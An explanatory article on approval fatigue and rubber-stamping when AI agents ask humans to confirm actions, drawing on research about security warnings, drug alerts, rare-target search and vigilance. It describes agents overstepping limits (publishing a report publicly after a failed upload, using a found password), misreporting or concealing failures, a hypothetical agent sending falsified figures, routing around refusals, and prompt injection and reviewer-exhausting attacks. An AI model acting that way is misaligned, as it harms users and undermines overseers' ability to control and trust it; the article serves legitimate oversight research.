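# Approval fatigue and rubber-stamping when AI agents ask for human confirmation

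## How agents ask for approval, and what can go wrong

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in a series of steps it chooses for itself. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering a question, an agent with access to an inbox and spreadsheets can search, read, write files and send messages until it judges the job finished. Some of these steps are hard to undo, so many agents first show an approval prompt and wait for a person to allow or refuse the proposed action. People answer many of these prompts, and most of the proposed actions are harmless. Someone who has already approved two hundred actions that day may well approve a dangerous one without reading the prompt.

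Agents vary in how much they leave to the user. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of deployed agents and their safety features, describes autonomy by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. Approval prompts make the user an approver. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the approver is often also the person who wants the work done, and so has to push the task forward while being ready to stop it.

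A language model only produces text, so it needs tools to do anything else. Tools are functions provided by other software, such as "search the mailbox" or "send a message". To use one, the model writes a tool call, which contains the tool's name and inputs, and the surrounding program executes it. Approval is possible because the program can wait for a person's decision before executing the call. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, lets the model choose which tools to call, and recommends that a person always be able to refuse.

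### One request from start to finish

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile a batch of suppliers' invoices and tells it that the outside auditor should get "summary totals only". The agent works through the invoices and writes a file called report.csv. For the last step, it produces a tool call to e-mail the file to the auditor, but the e-mail has not yet been sent.

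The program that runs the agent now compares the call with its rules. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its programming agent, deny rules block a call, ask rules raise a prompt, and allow rules let the call run without one. The program checks them in that order and applies the first match, so a broad deny rule overrides a narrow allow rule. If no rule matches, the outcome depends on the approval mode, a setting that determines which actions run without approval, which need approval, and which are blocked. In Claude Code's manual mode, commands that only read files generally run at once, while most commands that could change something raise a prompt. *Human in the Loop*, part of the documentation for the agent toolkit Strands Agents, describes nearly the same process, in which the program checks for the tool on an allowed list, then for an earlier grant of trust, and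 asks a person only if it finds neither.

The program, not the model, enforces these rules. In the invoice example, the user's instruction "Summary totals only" influences what the agent tries to do, but the program doesn't enforce it. A rule that permits e-mail to the auditor would match this call whatever report.csv contained.

A second model can also review requests in the person's place. Anthropic made this the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans in August 2026, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Many requests that would once have gone to a person now go to the model instead, unless the user chooses otherwise.

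When an agent asks for approval, the user sees a prompt, and its contents vary by product. A Claude Code prompt for a command shows a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command itself, and a question about whether to proceed. Other products ask little more than whether to allow the action, which leaves people essentially guessing, according to Wang, Li and Tian (2026) in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a plain summary of the action, a colour showing how hard it would be to undo, and a panel that opens to show why the agent wants to do it. In the invoice example, a typical prompt would be something like "Send report.csv to the auditor?"

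The user can then approve or refuse the action, and some products also let them edit it before approving. If the user approves, the program executes the call and sends the e-mail. In Claude Code, the user can add a comment to a refusal, which the agent receives as the reason before it continues working. A refusal without a comment in the main conversation ends the agent's turn. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) identifies a common pattern in such designs, in which the agent pauses before a consequential action, presents information to a person, and resumes only after an explicit decision that the system records.

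A single approval can cover later actions. Besides a plain yes, Claude Code often offers a yes with "don't ask again". If the user chooses this for a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), Claude Code saves an allow rule to a settings file and follows it in later sessions in the same project. For file changes, the permission ends with the session. A user who stored a similar permission for e-mails to the auditor would also have approved next month's attachment before it existed.

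### Why an agent would propose something harmful

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action. The most ordinary is too much initiative: the agent understands the goal and is trying to help, but goes further than the user would have approved. For example, it might find a supplier's password in an old message and log in to fetch a missing invoice. In a real case at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, so it published the report on a public code-sharing site instead. The engineers describe such behaviour as tricky to catch because it looks like reasonable problem-solving and involves no hostile reasoning.

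An agent can also be mistaken about what its action will affect. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched a computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The job might have belonged to someone else. In the invoice example, the agent could similarly confuse two contacts with the same surname, only one of whom is the auditor.

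In a prompt injection attack, an outsider chooses the agent's action by planting instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page or a document. The agent follows them as if they came from the user. In Hossain and colleagues' example, instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into report.csv. The final request still names a permitted tool, an approved recipient and an ordinary file. An attacker who knows that a person will review the request can also design the attack to get past the reviewer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites Google DeepMind researchers who anticipate attacks designed to wear reviewers out or show them a harmless-looking summary.

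The remaining possibility is a misaligned model, one that pursues a goal of its own. In March 2026 Anthropic's engineers wrote that they did not see this in practice, though they evaluate every model they release for it. A hypothetical case with invoices would be an agent whose real aim is to appear to have finished, and which sends the auditor figures it has adjusted so that they balance. A milder version of the problem requires no hidden goal. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that agents can give misleading accounts of their own behaviour, including reports that conceal failures. When the agent writes the description in the approval prompt, the reviewer has to rely on the system under review to describe its own actions.

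As Anthropic's engineers note, blocking the action works in all four cases, even if the user doesn't know which one they are facing. But the prompt may look almost identical across them, and the clue is not always on the screen. A careful reader could spot the wrong recipient in the prompt, but would have to open report.csv to see the raw rows inside it.

### Fatigue, rubber-stamping and how to count them

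Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that follows many approval prompts. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) illustrates it with two imaginary systems, one that sends its reviewer five requests a day and another that sends five hundred. The first reviewer can read every request, but by around the three-hundredth routine approval, the second is tired and inclined to keep clicking, and approves a malicious action along with the rest.

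Rubber-stamping means approving an action without judging it, and fatigue is only one cause. A person can rubber-stamp the first prompt of the morning because they are in a hurry or assume somebody else has checked. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, warns against reading repeated approval as growing trust, since it may come from habit or the need to keep work moving.

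Regulators have had to make the same distinction for automated decisions about people. In *Meaningful human involvement*, the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, asks whether a person has the "authority, discretion and competence" to alter a decision before it takes effect, or simply applies what the system produced. In one example, a manager receives job candidates scored red, amber or green, concentrates on the green ones and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO counts the red rejections as rubber-stamped. Since the same manager can review some decisions and rubber-stamp others, a company can't show that each decision was properly reviewed by pointing to a conscientious reviewer.

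The approval rate alone doesn't show whether people are catching dangerous actions. It is the share of all prompts that people approve, while the catch rate is the share of dangerous actions they refuse. Suppose an agent raises 1,000 prompts in a month, five of them for dangerous actions. A user who approves everything has an approval rate of 100% and a catch rate of zero. A user who refuses only the five dangerous actions has an approval rate of 99.5% and a catch rate of 100%, but one who instead refuses five harmless requests out of irritation has the same approval rate and a catch rate of zero. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve nearly all the prompts they see, which is consistent with all three cases.

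The other 995 prompts in the example are false alarms. A false alarm is any prompt, warning or refusal over a harmless action. False alarms don't necessarily mean that the system is badly designed. For example, a rule that requires approval for every e-mail to an outsider will mostly produce prompts about ordinary e-mails.

### Four ways an approval can be empty

A person can approve an agent's request without exercising any judgement, even though the log records a decision. This happens for different reasons, and a fix for one may not help with another. For example, a clearer prompt won't help someone who doesn't read it, and fewer prompts won't supply a missing fact. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a person can oversee a system effectively only with enough causal power over it, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control,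 and fitting intentions, meaning that they want to reduce the risk. When someone approves a request without judgement, at least one of these conditions is missing.

The most obvious problem is that the person may not check what they are approving, which needn't be a personal failing. Sterz and colleagues treat the ability to stay attentive as part of self-control, and give the example of overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, which could be so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. Incentives can also lead people to skip checks. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), describes how Australian welfare staff were formally responsible for checking automated debt notices, but many processed them without proper review, under targets that rewarded volume.

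Some people read a request but can't understand it. Many agents show the raw text of the command they want to run. Wang and colleagues observe that technical users can often judge these commands, but other people typically can't. If the request to e-mail report.csv appeared as a line of code, an accountant who knew the invoices well might still not know what it would do. Programmers can have trouble too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of how agents damage users' files, notes that complex one-line commands can be difficult to interpret, and that prompts show the command rather than its effect on the files.

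A user can understand a prompt and still lack the fact that should decide the answer. In the invoice example, the user can understand every word of "send report.csv to the auditor". But as Hossain and colleagues stress, the action is forbidden because of the relation between the attachment, the raw rows that went into it several steps earlier, and the restriction the user stated at the start. Short commands can have the same problem. Any programmer can understand an instruction to run setup.py, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. This case overlaps a little with not looking, since the user could have opened the file. How much a reviewer should investigate each request surely depends on how many requests there are.

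Finally, a person may see the problem but have no practical way to refuse. Sterz and colleagues call options such as a stop button that doesn't work "pseudo-options". More often, the option works but is too difficult to use. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into categories, and its advisers had the authority to override the result. The EDPS reports that the advisers had excessive workloads and no clear guidance on when to override it, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats the effort, delay and expense of intervening as part of whether a person can intervene.

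The user with the invoices might find it hard to refuse because an auditor expects the file in ten minutes and nobody has time to rebuild the report by hand. Refusing once may not end the matter either. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to look for alternative paths after a refusal, so a user who blocks the e-mail may next be asked to share the same file through a link.

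## Why people stop reading repeated warnings

Long before AI agents asked for approval, browsers warned people about dangerous websites and hospital software warned doctors about dangerous prescriptions. People dismissed many of these warnings, and researchers have spent about twenty years studying why. One reason is habituation, in which people respond less to something because they have seen it many times. Many of the warnings were also false alarms, and some people were right to ignore them.

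### What happens when a warning repeats

When someone sees a new warning, the brain forms a mental model of it and automatically compares later warnings with that model. If a later warning is similar enough, the brain suppresses its response, and the person relies on the model instead of looking again. Attention returns if the warning differs from the model. The model also fades with time, so a break from the warnings restores some of the response. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) takes this account from a 1970 theory of habituation. Because the process is unconscious, sincerely intending to read every prompt may not be much protection.

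People quickly habituate to repeated warnings. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) to record people's brain activity as they viewed security warnings. Activity in the visual processing areas dropped sharply at the second exposure and kept falling with later exposures. Packet Storm (2015) described a "large overall drop" after 13 exposures. The researchers also designed a "polymorphic" warning, which changes its appearance as it repeats. People habituated to it much less, both in the scanner and in a second experiment that tracked their mouse movements.

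Early experiments of this kind took place in a single session, so they couldn't show whether a night's rest undoes the effect. Vance and colleagues scanned 15 people on five consecutive days while tracking their eye movements. Each day the participants saw 40 security warnings, four times each, mixed with pictures of ordinary software. Half of the warnings always looked the same, while the rest appeared once with a symbol, once on a red background, once with a jiggle and once with a zoom. The average number of places where participants' eyes rested on a picture fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to make up for the overall decline, which was slower for the changing warnings.

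People in a scanner have nothing to lose by ignoring a warning, so the same researchers ran a field experiment on students' own phones. Each weekday for three weeks, the students downloaded three apps from an app store and ranked them. Before each installation, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers told the students to reject any app that requested one of four permissions, such as deleting their photos or charging purchases to their credit card. They used a quiz to check that the students knew the list, and warned them that they could lose their course credit if they reviewed too many dangerous apps.

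The students' catch rate started at 87%. By the end of the three weeks, it had fallen to 55% for students whose warnings always looked the same, but only to 76% for those whose warnings changed appearance. The 102 students in the analysis saw an average of about 71 warnings each over the experiment, or fewer than five per weekday. In the paper's statistical model, each additional unchanging warning cut the odds of refusal by about 2.7%. That effect is too small to notice from one warning to the next, but over 71 warnings it lowers the odds of refusal from about eight to one to slightly better than even.

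Some of the decline could have come from students learning that nothing bad happened when they installed a risky app. That wouldn't explain the 21-point gap between the two groups, because students were randomly assigned a kind of warning and the requests came from the same list. After the experiment, the students still rated their concern about the dangerous permissions at 6.03 out of 7 on average, compared with 1.97 for the safe ones. This is good evidence that people can approve requests they know they should refuse. It is weaker evidence that changing how warnings look is a lasting remedy, because the researchers had to rotate 16 variations to keep them fresh, and three weeks is too short to show whether people eventually get used to all of them.

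About a third of the warnings in this experiment were dangerous. Dangerous requests from an AI agent are presumably much rarer, and for separate reasons, people miss a larger share of them when they are rare.

### How habituation spreads to prompts people have never seen

Users can be habituated to a warning they have never seen before. If it looks like something familiar, the brain matches the two and responds weakly from the start. Psychologists call this generalisation.

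In *The Fog of Warnings* (2019), Vance, Eargle and colleagues ran an experiment with 600 people recruited online. The participants sorted pictures of Batman into cartoons and photographs, and after each picture they had to click "continue" on a small box that showed their score. A security warning replaced the first score box for some people and the fifteenth for others, who had already dismissed 14 score boxes.

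One of the warnings, a request for the user's location, looked almost the same as the score box. About 25% of people accepted it when it came first, and about 46% when it came after the score boxes. For a similar-looking request to install a browser extension, acceptance rose from about 25% to 39%, though the statistical evidence for that increase was weaker. Acceptance did not change significantly for two messages that looked quite different, one about saving a program and the other about opening a spreadsheet with macros.

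To check whether people were just tired, the researchers showed some participants a picture of a yellow duck instead of a warning. People took about as long to respond to the duck after 14 score boxes as they did at the start, which suggests that they could still pay attention to something new. The warnings are harder to compare with each other because they differed in what they asked for as well as in how they looked, and hardly anyone accepted the offer to save a program, even when it came first. The researchers also acknowledge that people may have become more absorbed in the task, or learned where to click.

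Three later experiments, two in the field and one with fMRI, support the same explanation. *The Fog of Warnings* (2025), a newer paper with the same main title, reports that habituation to ordinary notifications can carry over to warnings even when a person can consciously tell them apart. Changing how the warning looked, or how people responded to it, reduced the effect. Changing the response makes sense if people also learn a sequence of actions. Kirwan, Anderson and colleagues suggest in *Using fMRI to Measure Stimulus Generalization of Software Notification to Security Warnings* that people who have learned to dismiss boxes with a click might think again if a warning requires a swipe or a slider.

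This makes approval prompts for AI agents a hard case. The harmless box and the warning in the Batman experiment only resembled each other, but an agent's requests to run a test and to delete a directory will often appear in the same box, with the same buttons, and differ only in a line of text.

Consent dialogs may show the same spread on a larger scale. In *Trained to accept?*, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) showed 12 versions of a consent dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. The more a dialog looked like a software licence agreement, the more likely people were to accept it. Polite wording and buttons that made the choice sound voluntary reduced acceptance, contrary to the prediction from social psychology that polite requests get more agreement. Böhme and Köpsell suggest that years of compulsory licence agreements have trained people to accept anything that looks like one. The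 result fits that explanation, but they varied only the dialog and not how many licence agreements each person had seen before. Kirwan and colleagues therefore treat the spread from licence agreements to more serious matters as an observation that the experiment didn't test directly.

People can also ignore a warning because it interrupts them. *Research on the Timing of Security Warnings* (Schneier, 2016) describes a study by Brigham Young University and Google Chrome engineers in which up to 90% of users disregarded warnings that appeared while they were typing, watching a video or uploading files. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of doing two things at once, which can affect a first warning as much as a repeated one. Someone who does other work while an agent runs will get many of its approval prompts in the middle of that work.

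### Browser warnings: the same people, very different results

In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) tested whether people ignore nearly all warnings, as many security experts then believed and as habituation alone would predict. They used more than 25 million warnings that Chrome and Firefox showed to real users in the spring and early summer of 2013, and measured how often people clicked through, meaning they dismissed the warning and went on to the site. Malware warnings concern sites that may infect the computer, and phishing warnings concern sites that imitate others to steal passwords. SSL warnings appear when the browser can't confirm that it has a secure connection to the right site. Sometimes this happens because somebody is intercepting the traffic, but much more often the site's owner has set something up wrongly.

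| Warning | Firefox users who clicked through | Chrome users who clicked through |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most people heeded five of these six warnings. Earlier laboratory studies had found much higher click-through rates, often well over half, but many of those studies tested older designs. The laboratory setting also made a difference. In one study, more than 40% of participants said it had influenced them to click through, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task.

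The click-through rate in the table is 37 percentage points higher for Chrome's SSL warning than for Firefox's. Firefox's warning had a picture of a policeman and took three clicks to dismiss, while Chrome's took one. The extra clicks probably don't explain the gap. About 85% of users who reached Firefox's last dialog confirmed it, and Chrome's malware warning had a higher click-through rate than Firefox's even though it took more clicks to dismiss. Chrome also gave users no way past the SSL warning on some important sites, such as PayPal, so its rate left out cases where they might have been careful. Akhawe and Felt estimate that this could account for up to 15 of the 37 points.

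Firefox also remembered a user's exceptions by default, whereas Chrome showed the warning on every visit. Suppose someone turns back from one suspicious site but visits a second one nine times. They would see two warnings in Firefox and click through one, a rate of 50%, while the same behaviour in Chrome would produce ten warnings and nine click-throughs, a rate of 90%. An agent's approval rate likewise depends heavily on whether the product asks again about things the user has already allowed. The extra warnings may also have made Chrome users less attentive, but the study couldn't separate that from the effect of counting repeat visits.

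Some of the timing data looks like habituation. Of the people who clicked through Chrome's SSL warning, 47% did so within 1.5 seconds, while the same share of those who left the site took up to 3.5 seconds. People also clicked through the most common type of SSL error faster and more often than the others. Akhawe and Felt read this as a sign of warning fatigue, but they also offer an explanation for the difference in click-through that doesn't involve fatigue. The most common error appears every time someone visits a particular site, so regular visitors expect it, whereas an expired certificate on a site that used to work comes as a surprise.

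Technically skilled users were not necessarily more careful. Linux users clicked through 34.8% of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% for Windows users, even though Linux gives no extra protection against phishing. The researchers suggest that skilled users may be more willing to take risks or more confident in their own computers. Many users of programming agents are presumably also technically skilled.

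### Drug alerts and the cost of asking too often

Doctors often override drug safety warnings, even though they are trained professionals and the danger is to somebody else. When a doctor orders a drug on a computer, the software may warn about an allergy, a dose or an interaction with another drug. The doctor can then change the order or override the alert. Van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) reviewed the research in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of such alerts.

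People usually blame "alert fatigue", a term that covers both having too much work and becoming habituated to a particular alert. Ancker and colleagues (2017) tried to separate these explanations in *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue*, using three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians. Clinicians with more patients did not accept fewer alerts, as would be expected if too much work were the cause. Habituation should make acceptance of a newly introduced reminder start high and then decline, but the researchers found no such decline.

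Clinicians were less likely to accept alerts when more came at once and when more of them were repeats. Each additional reminder during a patient's visit lowered the likelihood of acceptance by 30%, and each increase of five percentage points in the share of repeated reminders lowered it by another 10%. A repeat was an alert that the clinician had already received for the same patient that year, and about a quarter of drug alerts were repeats. Repeats usually contain nothing new, so ignoring them may be sensible.

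The results from the clinics are hard to reconcile with the experiments on security warnings, where repetition alone made people less careful. But acceptance is a much cruder measure of attention than eye movements, because a clinician may read a reminder attentively and still decide against it. The clinic results are still a reason not to attribute every careless approval to habituation. Prompts that contain no new information may be a bigger problem than prompts that look alike.

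Ranking alerts by severity seems to help. *Tiering Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno et al., 2009) compared two academic hospitals that used the same information about drug interactions. One ranked its alerts by severity and treated the levels differently, while the other presented them all in the same way. Clinicians complied with 100% of the most severe alerts at the first hospital, where the software wouldn't let them continue past one, and 34% at the second. The moderately severe alerts are more informative because clinicians could override them at both hospitals. They complied with 29% of these where alerts were ranked and 10% where they weren't. The hospitals also had different staff, so ranking may not account for the whole gap.

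None of these figures shows how many overrides were mistakes. In *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients* (Nanji et al., 2014), reviewers assessed a sample of overrides against set criteria and judged about 53% of them appropriate. Clinicians overrode allergy alerts and alerts about patients' kidney function at almost the same rate, a little under 80%, but the reviewers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate and only 12% of the kidney overrides.

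### When ignoring a warning is reasonable

Herley (2009), in *So Long, and No Thanks for the Externalities*, argues that users who reject security advice are behaving rationally. Following the advice takes everyone a little time every day, while the attacks it prevents harm only a few people. He calculates that if users spent even a minute a day checking web addresses for signs of phishing, their time would be worth about a hundred times as much as all phishing losses. He also finds that practically all SSL certificate warnings were false alarms. On this view, people who dismiss the warnings aren't careless, since they have correctly learned to expect a false alarm.

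The browser data partly supports Herley's argument. Most people heeded malware and phishing warnings, which were almost always correct. They clicked through SSL warnings far more, and those were often false. Akhawe and Felt accept that dismissing a false SSL warning can be safe and rational, but they worry that a stream of false warnings teaches people to dismiss the real ones too. Herley's argument doesn't remove that danger, because ignoring a single real warning can be disastrous even when it is sensible to ignore that class of warnings as a whole.

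His reasoning also applies to the earlier example of an agent that raises 1,000 prompts in a month, five of them dangerous. Suppose each prompt takes 20 seconds to read properly. Reading them all takes about five and a half hours, or a little over an hour for each dangerous action, assuming the user catches every one. If the typical danger is a spoiled file that takes ten minutes to restore, the user is better off not reading. If it is a leaked customer database, reading every prompt is worth the time. The calculation also depends on who bears the loss. If an agent sends a supplier's bank details to the wrong person, the loss may fall on someone other than the user who saved 20 seconds, so a choice that is rational for the user can still be bad overall.

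People often have reasons for clicking through a warning. In *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings in the Field*, Reeder and colleagues (2018) surveyed more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users just after they had met a real warning. Users gave varied reasons that depended on the situation, and the researchers found no single dominant failure, such as habituation, behind bad decisions. Familiarity with the site seems to matter, however. In *Your Reputation Precedes You*, Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues found that Chrome users consistently heeded malware warnings about sites they hadn't visited before, but were much less predictable about sites they knew. Familiarity is a poor reason to proceed when attackers have compromised a trusted site.

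A survey can't settle how much of this is real deliberation, because people won't reliably report habituation if it is unconscious, and someone who clicked without thinking can easily give a reason when asked. Response time can't settle it either, because a person who recognises a familiar site, or a command they have seen an agent run fifty times, may need only a second to make a good decision.

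Better evidence comes from cases where the right answer is known independently, as with the students who had agreed in advance which permissions to refuse, or the overrides that reviewers checked afterwards. Another method is to change what a dialog says while keeping its appearance the same. Someone making a quick but genuine decision should notice the change, while someone responding out of habit won't. Vance and colleagues describe an online experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues (2013) that did this after showing people the same dialog many times in quick succession. Only 14% immediately noticed the change. The dialogs appeared much faster than warnings did in a browser, so that figure may exaggerate the problem for ordinary warnings, but a busy agent can come much closer to that pace.

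## Why rare dangerous requests are missed

People are more likely to miss a dangerous request when such requests are rare, even if they read every approval prompt and never get used to how the prompts look. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. People also detect fewer rare events the longer they watch for them, which is called the vigilance decrement. Neither effect depends on habituation, so varying the look of prompts may do little to reduce them.

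### Searching for weapons and tumours

In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to search for targets in pictures somewhat like those airport baggage screeners see. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, as Fleck and Mitroff (2007) report in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*. Wolfe and his colleagues later ran a similar comparison with guns and knives in X-ray images of luggage, which he describes in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*. People missed about 20% of the weapons when there were 20 in 40 bags, and about 40% when there were 20 in 1,000.

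Detection gets much worse when targets are rarer still. In *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players look for banned items in luggage. Players spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. A few of the rarest items may also be the hardest to see, which may explain some of the gap. The result still matters for agents because, even if one request in 100 is dangerous, any particular kind of danger, such as publishing a private file, will be rarer.

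Fleck and Mitroff accepted that people miss rare targets but disputed the reason. They asked 20 people to search for a tool among everyday objects, and let half of them press a key to correct their previous answer. People without the key missed 10% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 31% when only 2% did. People with the key missed 4% of common tools and 10% of rare ones, and that difference wasn't statistically significant. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that people had often seen the rare tool, but had already pressed "absent" out of habit. They doubted that this also explained missed tumours, because people in the experiment answered in under three seconds on average, while radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan.

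A later study of radiologists makes that doubt hard to sustain. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the normal work of 14 specialists at a Boston hospital. They spread the cases over nine months, so only about 1% of the mammograms the specialists read showed cancer. Six of the specialists later read all 100 in a single session and missed 12% of the cancers, compared with 30% in the clinic. In that session, all six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic.

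The clinic and the session differed in other ways besides the share of cancers, and the specialists knew that the session was a study. But Evans and colleagues point out that people should, if anything, be more motivated when they believe a real patient is involved. The effect doesn't appear in every medical task. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* (Nakashima and colleagues, 2013) found no increase in misses for rarer lesions, even among novices, and suggests that the task may have been too easy.

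### What rarity changes in the searcher

Wolfe and Van Wert (2010) gradually raised and lowered the share of bags with a weapon over 1,000 searches to test whether rarity makes people worse at telling a weapon from a hairdryer or just more reluctant to report one. According to their summary, quoted in Schneier's *The Limits of Visual Inspection* (2010), people's ability to tell weapons from other objects stayed the same. But the share of bags with a weapon changed how much evidence people needed before reporting one (the criterion) and how long they searched before giving up (the quitting threshold). When 98% of bags contained a weapon, people raised more false alarms.

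Later work strongly supports the shift in criterion. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. The criterion moved by about 1.8 standard deviations when targets became rare, while the change in people's ability to tell targets from non-targets was small and not statistically significant. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts in criterion, so the true average shift may be smaller.

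The role of the quitting threshold is less clear. In an eye-tracking study by Peltier and Becker, 10% of displays had a target, and in 76% of misses people had never looked at the target, which suggests they gave up too early. But Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues found an effect of similar size when people watched letters drift across a screen for 24 minutes and could not end a search early (*Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect*, 2024).

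### The arithmetic of refusing

Signal detection theory shows how someone can miss more dangerous requests without getting any worse at recognising them. Suppose each request gives the reviewer an impression of how suspicious it is, measured by a number *x*. For harmless requests, *x* follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For dangerous requests, the curve has the same shape but a higher average. The distance between the two averages is the reviewer's sensitivity, written d′. At d′ = 2 the curves overlap somewhat, so a few harmless requests look more suspicious than some dangerous ones. The reviewer refuses requests when *x* is above a chosen value, called the criterion.

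The best criterion depends on how common dangerous requests are. The likelihood ratio is the probability of getting a particular impression from a dangerous request, divided by the probability of getting it from a harmless one. If *p* is the share of requests that are dangerous, the odds of danger before reading are *p*/(1 − *p*), and multiplying them by the likelihood ratio gives the odds after reading. Refusing is the better choice when those odds, times the cost of a miss, exceed the cost of a false alarm. If correct approvals and correct refusals have equal payoffs, the reviewer should refuse when

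likelihood ratio > ((1 − *p*)/*p*) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss).

With d′ = 2, the likelihood ratio is e^(2*x* − 2). If half the requests are dangerous and both kinds of error are equally bad, the right-hand side is 1, so the reviewer should refuse whenever *x* is above 1. If only 1% are dangerous, the right-hand side is 99, and the criterion rises to about 3.3. The catch rate then falls from 84% to 10%, even though the reviewer is just as good at telling the requests apart.

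| Share of requests that are dangerous | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Likelihood ratio needed to refuse | Dangerous requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 84% | 16% |
| 1% | 1 | 99 | 10% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 100 | 0.99 | 84% | 16% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 9.99 | 44% | 1.6% |

This reviewer's 10% catch rate is low, but it minimises the total number of errors. Out of 1,000 requests, ten of them dangerous, the reviewer misses about nine dangerous ones and almost never refuses a harmless one. A reviewer who kept the old criterion would miss only one or two dangerous requests but refuse about 157 harmless ones.

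For an agent with access to a customer database, a miss is worse than a false alarm. If it is 100 times as bad, the right-hand side is 0.99 and the criterion returns almost exactly to where it was when half the requests were dangerous. The reviewer again catches 84% of dangerous requests and refuses about 158 harmless ones for every eight dangerous ones caught. Raising d′, for example by opening the attachment before answering, can help the reviewer catch more dangerous requests and refuse fewer harmless ones, but it takes time on every suspicious request.

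People don't adjust to the stakes as well as the formula prescribes. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023) reports experiments in which people found rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal. But when reward and frequency conflicted, frequency had the stronger effect. Wolfe argues in Scientific American that people have little voluntary control over this effect, so telling yourself that a search is important won't fix it.

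Other remedies have a poor record too. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list several that failed to remove the effect, including a forced delay before answering and a live display of the areas the searcher hadn't yet looked at. Having two people search has had mixed results. The researchers reduced misses by scattering extra known targets through the task, as in seeded tests, but mostly for targets that resembled the extra ones.

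### Long watches

The study of vigilance began during the Second World War, when British airborne radar observers searched for German submarines on long flights over the Bay of Biscay. They were trained and had every reason to pay attention, but they missed more signals as a flight went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate, and he reproduced the problem in the laboratory with a simulated radar display called the Clock Test. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a National Academies book on military teams, reports that accuracy fell by about 10% after half an hour and then declined more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. In later experiments with various tasks, at least half of the eventual decline came in the first 15 minutes.

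Mackworth also found that a half-hour break, an interruption by telephone or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, reports these findings and notes that researchers have long disagreed about what declines. In some experiments people become less able to distinguish signals, while in others they only become more reluctant to report them. People may also stop paying attention for a while and miss whatever happens then. When researchers reanalysed one large data set with a method that allows for such lapses, the evidence that people become less able to distinguish signals disappeared.

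The growing reluctance may be linked to the low-prevalence effect. Craig (1978) examined 30 published studies and argued that people start a watch expecting too many signals, then gradually report fewer as they learn how rare signals are. If so, this learning explains part of the vigilance decrement, and a new user might be more suspicious of approval prompts than someone who has used the same agent for a month, even if neither is tired.

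*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (2016) points out that signals in vigilance experiments soon vanish, whereas a medical image stays until the reader moves on. An approval prompt also waits for an answer, so a brief lapse in attention doesn't necessarily make the user miss a dangerous request. Vigilance research applies more directly to a user who lets an agent run without prompts and watches its output scroll past, ready to interrupt it.

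### Why a reliable agent can be harder to check

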